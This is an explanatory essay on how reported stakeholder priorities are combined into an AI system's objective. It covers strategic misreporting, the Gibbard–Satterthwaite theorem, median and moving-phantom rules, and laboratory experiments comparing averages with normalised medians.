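# Setting AI objectives from stakeholders' reported priorities: aggregation rules and strategic misreporting

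## How reported priorities become an objective, and why people may misreport them

An AI system's objective is what its training or programming steers it towards. It may be a score to raise, a policy to follow, or a set of weights on goals such as helpfulness and safety. Developers often set it by asking several parties what matters to them and combining the answers. The parties may be users, paid raters, regulators, or the staff of an organisation that the system will affect. They rarely agree, so someone has to choose how to combine their answers. Anyone who knows or can guess the method may get a result they prefer by misreporting their priorities. This problem predates AI and is studied in social choice theory, which examines how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and in mechanism design, which examines how to write the rules for a decision when the participants have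 their own aims.

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes donated food to food pantries and similar organisations, choosing among hundreds of possible recipients. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes how researchers asked a few dozen people to compare possible recipients two at a time. The group included donors, recipient organisations, volunteers who deliver the food and the charity's employees, and many of them answered as many as 100 questions. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model that predicted that person's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. *The Right to AI* (2025), which calls the project by its name, WeBuildAI, reports that on historical data the resulting algorithm gave organisations in poorer areas with little access to food more priority than human-led matching had. The food pantries that took part were therefore helping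 to write the rule for distributing food to them.

### From priorities to an objective

The process has the same steps wherever it occurs. A stakeholder, a person or organisation whose reported priorities help set the objective, has true priorities that nobody else can observe, and gives a report. An aggregation rule is a function that combines everyone's reports into one objective, policy or set of weights, which developers then build or train the system to pursue. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace these steps for language models. They point out that errors can grow along the way, because when training pushes hard towards a learned score, a small gap between the scores of two answers can shift much of the model's behaviour from one to the other.

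Goal weights and influence weights are easy to confuse. Goal weights are how much each goal counts in the objective, for example 60 points for safety and 40 for helpfulness. Influence weights are how much each stakeholder's report counts in the aggregation. If the rule is a weighted average, doubling a regulator's influence weight moves the weight on every goal towards what the regulator reported, rather than doubling the weight on safety. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a framework for groups that fund projects from a shared budget, keeps the two kinds of weight separate. Participants distribute their support over fields of impact, and an algorithm turns these distributions into a weight for each field. Participants decide separately how much of the budget should follow individual votes and how much should follow the fields.

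Influence weights are often equal, which makes a rule anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's ballots does not change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions reasons to depart from anonymity, such as some evaluators having more experience, or some having taken their opinions from others. Unequal influence can also arise without anyone choosing it. When a company trains a model on pooled judgments from contractors who do not resemble the public, everyone outside the pool has an influence weight of zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as optimising an implicit aggregation rule and not society's preferences.

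Priorities can reach the rule in several forms:

- Stakeholders split a fixed number of points among named goals. The report is then already a set of goal weights.
- They compare outputs in pairs and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, the people who do this are labelers, and developers fit a scoring function to their choices. Ratings on a scale and rankings of several outputs are close relatives.
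- They give demonstrations, by writing the answer they would have wanted or doing the task themselves, and leave an algorithm to work out the priorities behind it.
- They write down principles. In constitutional AI, a list of such principles guides a model that judges outputs in place of human labelers. Somebody must still decide whose principles go on the list.

Conitzer and colleagues want a format to be natural for people, informative about their values, and usable in training. An open comment box meets the first two criteria, but current methods cannot readily train on it. Formats also differ in what stakeholders judge. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) separates preferences over a system's outputs from preferences over its parameters. Comparisons are about outputs, whereas point splits are about parameters, so a stakeholder who wants to misreport in a point split can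 see exactly which number to change.

### Three stakeholders with 100 points each

Suppose a developer, a body representing users and a regulator must settle the goal weights of one AI system. Each has 100 points to divide among helpfulness, safety and privacy. Their true ideal points, the divisions they would choose if they could decide alone, are these:

| Stakeholder | Helpfulness | Safety | Privacy |
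|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Users | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Regulator | 10 | 60 | 30 |

The developer wants more helpfulness than the users or the regulator do, so it can expect their reports to pull the combined figure below the 60 points it wants. It might report 80 or 90 instead, hoping to bring that figure closer to 60. The users want the same weight on safety as the developer, but they know the regulator wants more. To offset the regulator, they could give safety no points and move those points to privacy, which they value more than the others do. The regulator is the only one that wants more than 20 points on safety, so it has an obvious reason to put all 100 there.

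If the regulator put all its points on safety, it would give up its say on privacy, which it values at 30 points. Because points are limited, exaggerating one goal means understating another. Whether this helps the regulator depends on the aggregation rule and on what the other two stakeholders report.

When a rule averages people's ratings, a person can gain by misreporting theirs. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the first person honestly reports a 3, the average is 5. If they report a 0 instead, the average is 4, which is closer to the rating they think is right.

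### Misreports, mistakes and sabotage

A misreport here is a report that a stakeholder knowingly makes different from their true priorities to influence the outcome. Many reports are wrong for other reasons, such as when people misread the question, get tired, or have no settled view until someone asks. Practitioners interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) described stakeholders who, partway through a round of pairwise comparisons, began to wonder whether they should care about poverty rates and income because they realised other people might. Their later answers contradict their earlier ones, but both can be honest.

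We can tell these cases apart by asking what the stakeholder would report if that report alone decided the outcome. A strategic stakeholder would tell the truth, because there would be no other reports to counteract. A confused stakeholder would still report the wrong priorities. A saboteur, who wants the system to fail, would report whatever did the most damage.

This difference affects which remedy works. RLHF methods generally assume that labelers' choices reflect one underlying standard plus random noise. More data helps with random noise but not with misreports, which bias the result in the same direction each time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats combining conflicting preferences as a mechanism-design problem as well as an optimisation problem. Sabotage and voting several times under different names each need other defences.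 A rule that makes honesty the best policy for every account can still be exploited by someone who holds several accounts.

Finding out how often people misreport requires data, not just reasoning about their incentives. The Pittsburgh researchers found their participants exceptionally thoughtful when answering. This is consistent with honesty, but someone misreporting carefully would also seem thoughtful.

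### Strategyproof rules

A rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if no stakeholder can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $f$ for the aggregation rule, $t_i$ for stakeholder $i$'s true priorities, $u_i$ for the utility those priorities give to each outcome, and $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports. Then $f$ is strategyproof if

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

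for every stakeholder $i$, all possible true priorities $t_i$, every alternative report $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$. The largest amount by which the right-hand side can exceed the left, over all the reports $i$ could make, is $i$'s regret from telling the truth. Under a strategyproof rule it is always zero. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work that trains neural networks to act as auction rules with regret as a penalty, and they warn that a weak search for profitable lies will underestimate it. A rule can look truthful because nobody has looked hard enough for the lie.

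Requiring honesty to be optimal whatever the others report makes this standard demanding but also useful. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, note that honesty stays optimal even for people whose beliefs about each other are wrong or inconsistent, so the designer does not need to know those beliefs.

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh list several harms from manipulation, though they acknowledge that some political theorists think supporters of democracy need not worry about it. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and afterwards nobody can find out how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain at the expense of the rest. Everyone spends effort working out how to vote. The advantage to well-informed voters seems the most serious harm for AI objectives, because a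 developer will usually understand the aggregation rule far better than users do.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that strategyproof rules are very scarce. Take any rule that

1. picks a single outcome without using chance,
2. has at least three outcomes that can actually occur, and
3. allows stakeholders to hold any preferences whatever over those outcomes.

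If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship: one fixed stakeholder always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.

A three-voter example from Conitzer and Walsh, adapted to the setting above, shows how a party can gain by misreporting. The parties must pick one of three objectives, which put helpfulness, privacy or safety first. The objective with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to helpfulness. The developer votes for helpfulness. The users, who care equally about helpfulness and privacy, vote for privacy. The regulator prefers safety, then privacy, then helpfulness. If it votes honestly, there is a three-way tie and helpfulness, its last choice, wins. If it votes for privacy, privacy wins two to one. A different voting method would remove this particular opportunity, but by the theorem, any method that meets the three conditions and is not a dictatorship lets some party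 gain by misreporting in some case.

The theorem does not apply when there are only two possible outcomes. In that case, ordinary majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the outcome one likes less can only help that outcome. The theorem also establishes only that someone can gain by lying under some combination of preferences. It does not establish how common such combinations are.

Collecting points, ratings or comparisons instead of rankings does not avoid this problem. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived the result from a more general one that covers any procedure in which people's moves determine an outcome without chance. Outside the trivial cases, no such procedure gives every participant a move that is best regardless of what the others do.

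Designers also cannot safely assume that a successful lie will be hard to find. Under many common voting rules, a stakeholder who knows the other votes can quickly find a successful manipulation with a simple procedure. Under a few rules, such as the single transferable vote, finding one is computationally hard in the worst case. Keeping stakeholders ignorant of the rule or of each other's reports can weaken their incentives to misreport, but designers often cannot guarantee that ignorance, and Conitzer and colleagues compare this approach to computer security through obscurity.

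### Letting chance decide

The theorem covers only rules without chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) examined whether a lottery could get around it. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each outcome. Under these rules, a ranking alone does not determine whether someone gains by misreporting. A person who ranks $a$ over $b$ over $c$ might prefer a certain $b$ to a coin flip between $a$ and $c$, or the reverse, depending on how much they like $b$. Gibbard therefore required honesty to maximise expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the person's true ranking.

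Under some rules, stakeholders cannot gain by misreporting. One is random dictatorship, which draws one stakeholder by fixed probabilities and selects that stakeholder's favourite outcome. Lying cannot help because a stakeholder's report has no effect unless that stakeholder is drawn, and then the rule selects whichever outcome the report ranks first. Another rule draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them.

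Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of rules that are either *unilateral*, meaning only one person's ballot can affect the result, or *duple*, meaning only two outcomes can ever occur. If there are at least three outcomes and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below some other, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis from ranked ballots to any procedure with finitely many moves.

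He called the examples unattractive. One drawback for setting an objective is that a random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that the developer, the users and the regulator all rank second, even if they each like it almost as much as their first choice. It does give each of them some chance of getting their first choice, which a fixed dictatorship does not.

### Preferences along a line

The more productive way out is to restrict which preferences people may hold. Suppose the stakeholders are choosing one number, such as how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferences are single-peaked if each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less and less as they move away from it in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the example of income tax, where it would be odd for a politician whose favourite rate is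 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third. Good rules exist once odd preferences of this kind are ruled out.

The simplest is the median. Let an odd number $n$ of stakeholders each report an ideal point, and let the outcome $m$ be the middle report. Here is why nobody can gain by lying:

- A stakeholder whose true ideal point is $m$ already has what it wants.
- Take a stakeholder whose ideal point lies below $m$ and who reports it honestly. At least $(n+1)/2$ of the reports are at $m$ or above, and this stakeholder's is not one of them. Those reports stay put whatever the stakeholder does, so the median cannot fall below $m$. A false report leaves it alone or pushes it up, further from the stakeholder's ideal point, and with single-peaked preferences that is no gain.
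- The same argument, turned around, covers a stakeholder whose ideal point lies above $m$.

In the rating example, one person believes the right rating is 3, and the other two report 6. The median is 6 whether the first person reports 3 or 0.

The median has relatives. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that they all come from adding fixed ballots, now known as phantom votes, to the real ones. A rule on the line is strategyproof, treats all stakeholders alike and never picks an outcome that everyone would agree to change if and only if it has the form

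$$f(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \text{median}(r_1,\dots,r_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}),$$

where the designer chooses the phantom votes $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}$ in advance. Without the requirement about unanimous improvements, there are $n+1$ phantoms. On single-peaked preferences these rules also resist groups: no set of stakeholders can coordinate their reports so that all of them gain.

If the phantoms are sorted in increasing order, $\alpha_k$ is the outcome when $k$ stakeholders report the top of the scale and everyone else reports the bottom. With three stakeholders and two phantoms, a designer who sets both phantoms at 10 always gets the highest report, so on a scale of caution the most cautious stakeholder decides. Setting one phantom at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Spacing them evenly, at about 3.3 and 6.7, brings the rule closer to an average. For example, if two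 people report 0 and one reports 10, the ordinary median is 0, while the evenly spaced version gives 3.3, the same as the mean.

Jennings and colleagues proved that even spacing yields the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way. It also gives the highest expected social welfare, the total of the stakeholders' utilities, if utility depends on the $L_2$ (root-of-squares) distance between outcome and ideal points and every ideal point is equally likely beforehand. A designer can therefore protect against lying without letting a bare majority decide everything, but has to fix the phantoms before the reports come in.

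All this depends on people's preferences actually being single-peaked. A designer could reject any report that does not fit the pattern, but as Conitzer and Walsh remark, that would force people with other preferences to misreport them. The options must also lie on a line. Splits between two goals do, because the second goal gets whatever the first leaves. With three or more goals there is no such line, and taking the median for each goal separately can fail.

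## Averages and medians of reported weights: a laboratory experiment

The average of several 100-point splits also adds up to 100, so averaging is the obvious rule to try when there are three or more goals. In the running example, honest reports from the developer, the users and the regulator average to (36.7, 33.3, 30) for helpfulness, safety and privacy. The regulator's ideal point is (10, 60, 30), so the result is at a distance of 53.3 from it, the sum of the gaps on the three goals (26.7 + 26.7 + 0).

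If the regulator reports (0, 100, 0) instead, the result is (33.3, 46.7, 20) and the distance falls to 46.7, even though the regulator loses 10 points of privacy that it wanted. Reporting (0, 70, 30) would give the same distance, with a smaller gain on safety but with privacy where the regulator wants it. Both lies help the regulator because they put zero on helpfulness, where the other two stakeholders pull the average far above its ideal.

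### Extreme reports in equilibrium

The developer and the users can exaggerate too. We can see where this ends by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own. Rollmann's doctoral thesis, *Voting over Resource Allocation*, gives a small example with two goals. A volleyball team has €100 to divide between balls and jerseys, and its three members would like to spend €25, €40 and €65 on balls. In equilibrium they ask for €0, €20 and €100. The average is €40, so the middle member gets what they want by asking for half of it. The other two are still dissatisfied, but their requests are already at the limits of the scale.

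With $n$ stakeholders, each point that one of them moves between goals shifts the average by $1/n$ of a point, whatever the others report. A stakeholder who finds the result too high on helpfulness and too low on safety therefore gains by moving points from helpfulness to safety until the result matches the stakeholder's ideal point or there are no helpfulness points left to move. If all the ideal points differ, the result can match only one of them, so in equilibrium at most one person gives points to every goal, as Puppe and Rollmann (2021) show in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. Everyone else gives all 100 points to one goal when there are two goals, and leaves at least one goal at zero when there are three.

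The running example has an equilibrium in which all three stakeholders misreport their priorities. The developer puts all its points on helpfulness, the users put all theirs on privacy and the regulator puts all its points on safety, so each goal ends up with 33.3 points. The users and the regulator end up as far from their ideal points as they would with honest reports (26.7 and 53.3 respectively), while the developer's distance rises from 46.7 to 53.3.

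With two goals, this kind of waste cannot happen. Averaging has a single equilibrium, and its result is efficient, meaning that any change that suited one person better would suit another worse. Puppe and Rollmann note that with three goals there can be several equilibria, some of them inefficient.

### Medians that miss the total

The median protects against exaggeration when there is one number to choose, so a designer might take the median report on each goal separately. In the running example the medians are 40 for helpfulness, 20 for safety and 30 for privacy, which add up to 90 rather than 100. The total can also exceed 100. If three people report (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), every median is 50 and the total is 150.

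The normalised median, which the economist Klaus Nehring suggested, repairs this by rescaling. If $m_g$ is the median report on goal $g$ and there are $L$ goals, then

$$\text{weight on goal } g \;=\; 100 \times \frac{m_g}{m_1 + \dots + m_L}.$$

(If every median is zero, the goals share the points equally.) Honest reports in the running example now give (44.4, 22.2, 33.3), at a distance of 75.6 from the regulator's ideal point. If the regulator reports (0, 100, 0), the median for privacy drops to 20 and the other two medians do not change. The rescaled result is (50, 25, 25), which increases the regulator's distance to 80, so the lie that helped the regulator under the average now hurts it.

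The regulator can still benefit from a smaller misreport. If it reports (10, 64, 26), understating privacy by only four points, the medians become 40, 20 and 26. Rescaling turns them into (46.5, 23.3, 30.2), at a distance of 73.5. Lowering the median on one goal causes the others to be scaled up more, and anyone who can move a median can use this.

Puppe and Rollmann give a case in which the gain is much larger. Five people divide 100 units among three projects, and their ideal points are these:

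| Person | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| *Median* | *10* | *10* | *60* |

Honest reports give medians that total 80, and a rescaled result of (12.5, 12.5, 75). Person 1 thinks this gives project 3 too much. If person 1 reports (35, 35, 30), the median on project 3 falls to 30 while the other two stay at 10. The total is now 50, so rescaling doubles each median and gives (20, 20, 60), exactly what person 1 wanted. Person 1 gets this result by requesting half of what they want for the project they care about most, which a person is unlikely to try first.

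Puppe and Rollmann prove that, under the normalised median, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium when one person's ideal point is the median on every goal. For three or more goals, there are other rules under which no one can ever gain by misreporting, but they chose to test the normalised median because it is simple to state.

### How the experiment worked

In October 2015, 120 participants, mostly students, took part in a laboratory experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They were split into 24 fixed groups of five, and in each round every group divided 100 units among three unnamed projects. Half of the groups used the average and half used the normalised median.

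The researchers assigned each participant an ideal point instead of using the participant's own opinion. Each round, participants earned $10 + 760/(4+d)$ cents, where $d$ was the distance between the group's result and their ideal point. They earned €2 for a perfect match, only 32 cents at a distance of 30, and about 14 cents for the worst possible result. Average earnings were €13.98, including €5 for turning up.

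The experiment used four sets of ideal points, and each group played three of them. For each set, a group first played five rounds in which participants knew only their own ideal point, then three in which they saw everyone's. After each round, participants learned the result but not who had reported what.

In two of the sets, including the one in the table above, one participant could profit by lying under the normalised median. In the other two, one participant was at the median on every project, so honesty by everyone was an equilibrium. For each set, the equilibrium that the researchers considered most natural to play led to the same result under both rules. If participants had reasoned their way to that equilibrium, the choice of rule would not have affected anyone's payoff.

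### What the participants reported

Under the average, when participants had no information about the others, the share of honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% by the fifth. Over all rounds, 36% of reports matched the equilibrium prediction exactly, and another 13% came close. For nearly every participant, the predicted report gave at least one project nothing, and it usually gave a single project everything. Participants came closer to the prediction when they could see the others' ideal points, and they improved with practice.

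Participants did much worse when the best lie was less obvious. In one set of ideal points, a participant who wanted (30, 15, 55) should in equilibrium have put all 100 units on the first project, because the others were already oversupplying the third. Only 11% of the reports in that set matched the equilibrium. Even so, 28% were the best reply to the rest of the group's reports in the previous round, so these participants were often still reporting strategically without having worked out the equilibrium.

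Under the normalised median, 19% of reports were honest, compared with 6% under the average. The median's share is surprisingly low, since honesty was part of the predicted equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles. However, 60% of reports were best responses, meaning that the participant could not have done better if the other four had been honest. Many participants had noticed that their exact number did not matter. Someone who wants 10 units for a project whose median is 20 can report 0, 10 or 15 with the same effect, and people in this position often reported a false number. Some wrote in a questionnaire that they had "tried to irritate the others".

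When everyone's ideal points were visible, 42% of the reports from participants who could influence the result were honest, compared with 19% of the reports from the rest.

These results do not support the assumption, which economists sometimes make, that people tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. A developer might therefore get a reasonable objective from the median of the reported goal weights and still be wrong to publish the individual reports as a record of what its users value.

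None of the participants who could have exploited the normalised median did so. In the example above, the lie would have raised person 1's pay from 32 cents to €2 in a single round if the other four were honest. They rarely were, so exactly this opportunity seldom arose. The result shows that students did not spot a counterintuitive trick in a few minutes, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is safe.

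### Which rule left people better off

Social welfare was higher under the normalised median, whether or not participants could see each other's ideal points:

| | Average | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per person and round, ideal points hidden | 32.8 cents | 36.8 cents |
| Payoff per person and round, ideal points visible | 34.2 cents | 43.4 cents |
| Efficient results, ideal points hidden | 73% | 69% |
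| Efficient results, ideal points visible | 65% | 89% |

The differences in payoff were statistically significant, as was the difference in efficiency when ideal points were visible. Because the predicted equilibrium results were identical, Puppe and Rollmann conclude that the gap comes solely from the rules, at least when ideal points were visible. Misjudged reports matter more under the average because every one of them changes the result, while most don't change the median.

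The size of the normalised median's advantage depends on the payoff formula, which gives a very high payoff for a perfect match and nearly the same payoff for bad and terrible results. This favours a rule that often selects somebody's exact ideal point. The normalised median still did better when results were measured by plain distance, but the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.049$).

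In the running example with honest reports, moving from the average to the normalised median reduces the three stakeholders' combined distance from 126.7 to 120 but raises the regulator's own distance from 53.3 to 75.6. Under the experiment's formula, that increase would cost the regulator less than 4 cents. A regulator that gives extra weight to large misses would consider its loss greater than the formula implies.

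### Two goals, and averages without the extremes

Earlier experiments studied the simpler problem of choosing a single number. Theorists disagreed about how much people would exaggerate when votes are averaged, so Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had participants choose the quantity of a public good this way. Puppe and Rollmann consider their own results under the average consistent with that study. They also cite a 2014 thesis by V. Block that compared the average with the median directly. There too, many people who could not affect the median gave untrue reports that did not harm their interests.

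A popular compromise is the trimmed mean, an average taken after discarding the highest and lowest reports. Many people assume that trimming removes the reason to exaggerate. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, show that it mostly does not. Take five people with ideal points at 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Under the plain average, the first three report 0 and the other two report 100, for a result of 40.
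- If the rule drops one report from each end, 0, 0 and 100 remain and the result is 33.3. The same five lies are still an equilibrium, even if groups of people can coordinate their reports.
- If it drops two from each end, only the median is left. The person at 25 can now do no better than to tell the truth, and the result is 25.

An exaggerated report can thus be worth making even if the rule discards it, because it keeps somebody else's extreme report in the count.

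Louis and colleagues also connect these equilibria to Moulin's phantom votes. When five people report strategically under the plain average, the equilibrium result is the median of their true ideal points and four phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80. When the options lie on a line, a designer who wants this result can therefore get it from honest reports by using the median with evenly spaced phantoms.

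The experiment tested the three rules on 135 students in Cyprus, who played up to 80 rounds in groups of five. Participants knew each other's ideal points and could watch the votes change on screen before time ran out. The average report was 20.3 points away from the person's ideal point under the plain average and 19.5 under the trimmed version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the median, it was 12.5 points away overall and 2.8 for the person in the middle, whose vote decided the result.

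*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, finds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. The regulator in the running example faces the same trade-off.

### From students to companies and regulators

The three-goal experiment has had little direct follow-up. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in voting over budget allocations*, tested the two rules outside the laboratory by letting students divide real money between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden. But they were studying turnout, and found no significant difference in it between the rules. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, name only the Karlsruhe and Cyprus studies as notable laboratory tests of how trimming changes people's votes.

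They also recall the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that experiments pay people very little to make decisions they never face in ordinary life. Companies and regulators have far more at stake than the Karlsruhe students did, and they can put staff on the problem for weeks.

This makes the laboratory evidence on the average more worrying. If students learned to exaggerate within five rounds without knowing what the others wanted, a company's policy team can surely do it. The students' failure to exploit the normalised median is much less likely to carry over to real stakeholders, because a regulator can find the report that benefits it, (10, 64, 26), with a spreadsheet and a fair guess at what the other two will report.

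The students, however, had no reputation to protect, because they reported anonymously and on preferences that the researchers had assigned them. Krumer and colleagues studied halfpipe judges in freestyle skiing, who do have reputations to protect because their scores appear next to their names. Until the 2018/19 season, the sport averaged the scores of five judges. It then moved to panels of six or more and began to drop the highest and lowest scores, crossing them out on the published results.

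Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.37 points more, on a scale of 100, than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards the gap was 0.13 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding a sixth judge could by itself have shrunk the gap by at most a fifth. But the drop in the gap is not statistically significant over the whole sample of 29,383 scores. The drop is clear in the men's finals, but the bias hardly changed in the women's finals. At most, these data support the idea that trimming may restrain people who would be embarrassed to see their score struck out, even though a judge who cared only about the result would still have reason to inflate the score.

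LIBOR, for years the main benchmark for interest rates on loans between banks, is a less encouraging precedent. It was a trimmed mean of rates that banks submitted, calculated after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. In 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays for submitting false rates.

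## Rules that make honest weights the best report

The normalised median rescales to reach 100 points, and the regulator exploited that rescaling when it understated privacy. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to reach the full total without letting anyone gain by misreporting. Their guarantee depends on each stakeholder judging a result by its distance from their ideal point, measured as the sum of the gaps on all the goals. They had city budgets in mind, but a split of 100 points among goals has the same form.

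### Phantom votes that rise with a clock

Moulin's phantom votes stay fixed, whereas Freeman and colleagues let theirs move. With $n$ stakeholders, the procedure has four steps:

1. Put $n+1$ phantom votes at zero on every goal and start a clock.
2. As the clock runs, the phantoms rise along paths that the designer fixed in advance. Each phantom has the same height on every goal.
3. At each moment, take the median of the $n$ real reports and the $n+1$ phantoms on each goal.
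4. Stop when the medians add up to the whole budget. Those medians are the result.

In symbols, let $p_{i,j}$ be the share that stakeholder $i$ reports for goal $j$, and let $f_k(t)$ be the height of phantom $k$ at time $t$. Goal $j$ receives

$$a_j = \text{median}\big(f_0(t^*),\dots,f_n(t^*),\,p_{1,j},\dots,p_{n,j}\big),$$

where $t^*$ is a time at which the $a_j$ add up to 1. Such a time always exists, because the medians start at zero, rise without jumps and would eventually total more than the budget. If the total stays at exactly 1 for a while, every moment in that stretch gives the same result.

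Each choice of paths gives a different rule, and together these rules are called moving-phantom mechanisms. In the one called Independent Markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise, until they reach the top of the scale:

$$f_k(t) = \min\{t(n-k),\,1\} \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,n.$$

With three stakeholders the phantoms are therefore at $3t$, $2t$, $t$ and 0. The running example develops as follows, in points out of 100:

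| Clock | Phantoms | Helpfulness | Safety | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 60, 40, 20, 0 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| **0.3** | **90, 60, 30, 0** | **40** | **30** | **30** | **100** |
| 0.4 | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

The three reports for safety are 20, 20 and 60. At $t = 0.3$, the seven values in order are 0, 20, 20, 30, 60, 60 and 90, so the median is 30. The weights for the other two goals are calculated the same way, and the result is (40, 30, 30).

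At $t = 0.2$ the medians equal the ordinary medians, which add up to ten points too few. Between 0.2 and 0.3 the median for helpfulness stays at 40, the users' report, and the median for privacy stays at 30, the regulator's report. Only the median for safety is still rising, so safety gets all ten missing points.

If the regulator reports (0, 100, 0) instead of (10, 60, 30), the result is still (40, 30, 30). Its report was already below the median on helpfulness and above it on safety, and both remain true. On privacy its report drops from 30 to 0, but a phantom at 30 replaces it as the middle value. The smaller misreport that helped the regulator under the normalised median, (10, 64, 26), doesn't change the result either. Even if the developer reported (100, 0, 0) at the same time as the regulator's extreme report, the result would be the same.

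Stakeholders lose nothing by misreporting when it doesn't change the outcome, so they may still send insincere reports, as many students in Karlsruhe did under the normalised median.

### Why moving the clock does not pay

With fixed phantoms, a false report can only push a median away from the liar's ideal point. Here the phantoms depend on the reports, so it seems a stakeholder could misreport the weight of one goal to stop the clock earlier or later, which would shift the weights of the other goals.

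The developer can try this. Its ideal point is (60, 20, 20), so (40, 30, 30) gives it too little helpfulness and too much of the other two. Suppose it reports (60, 0, 40), doubling its request for privacy. We can split the effect into two stages, as Freeman and colleagues do in their proof.

With the clock still at 0.3, privacy rises from 30 to 40 and the total becomes 110. Turning the clock back to 0.2 returns the total to 100 by lowering safety from 30 to 20, exactly the developer's ideal. The result is (40, 20, 40). It is 10 points further from the developer's ideal on privacy and 10 points closer on safety, so the developer's summed distance is still 40.

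The general proof shows that a stakeholder can never gain by misreporting. Let $y_j$ be the change the misreport causes on goal $j$ when the clock is held fixed.

- Every such change is away from the liar's ideal point or zero, so this stage increases the summed distance by $\sum_j |y_j|$.
- The total is now off by $\sum_j y_j$, and the clock has to correct it. All medians move in the same direction when the clock moves, so together they move by exactly $\big|\sum_j y_j\big|$. At best, all of that movement is towards the liar's ideal point.

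Since $\big|\sum_j y_j\big|$ is never larger than $\sum_j |y_j|$, the second stage cannot recover more than the first one lost. This argument works for every member of the family, whatever paths the phantoms take. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) adapts phantom rules to budgets in whole units, such as 100 indivisible points, and the adapted rules remain truthful when the reports are also in whole units.

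The proof depends on a one-point loss on privacy cancelling a one-point gain on safety, which is a strong assumption about what the developer in the example cares about.

### Proportional shares or the highest welfare

Independent Markets is named after another way to calculate the same result. Each goal has its own market, and every market sells the same quantity of some good. Every stakeholder has one dollar to spend in each market, and values a unit of the good at the share it wants that goal to have. The quantity is adjusted until the prices in all the markets add up to one dollar, and those prices are the goal weights.

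A voting game also produces this result. Each stakeholder gets one credit per goal and may spend all or part of it on that goal. The goals share the budget in proportion to the credits spent on them. Stakeholders gain by spending the full credit on each goal they consider underfunded and nothing on goals they consider overfunded. In the running example, the regulator spends a full credit on safety, the users spend a full credit on privacy and a third of one on helpfulness, and the developer spends a full credit on helpfulness. The totals are $1\tfrac{1}{3}$ for helpfulness and 1 each for safety and privacy, which again gives (40, 30, 30). Freeman and colleagues prove that this game always has exactly one equilibrium result, the one that Independent Markets computes from honest reports. Under Independent Markets, a stakeholder with a good strategist therefore has no advantage over one without.

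An older market rule, the parimutuel consensus of Eisenberg and Gale, gives each person a single dollar to spend across all the markets. With three goals, people can manipulate it. If one person wants (0, 50, 50) and another wants (50, 50, 0), honest reports give prices of a third each. If the first person reports (0, 0, 100) instead, the outcome becomes (25, 25, 50), and the summed distance between it and what they want falls from 66.7 to 50.

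The rule at the other end of the family moves its phantoms one at a time. The first goes from the bottom of the scale to the top, then the second starts, and so on. This rule always picks a division with the highest social welfare, meaning the smallest total of everyone's distances. If several divisions tie, it picks the most even one. In the running example it also chooses (40, 30, 30), where the three distances are 40, 20 and 60. Their total of 120 is the lowest possible.

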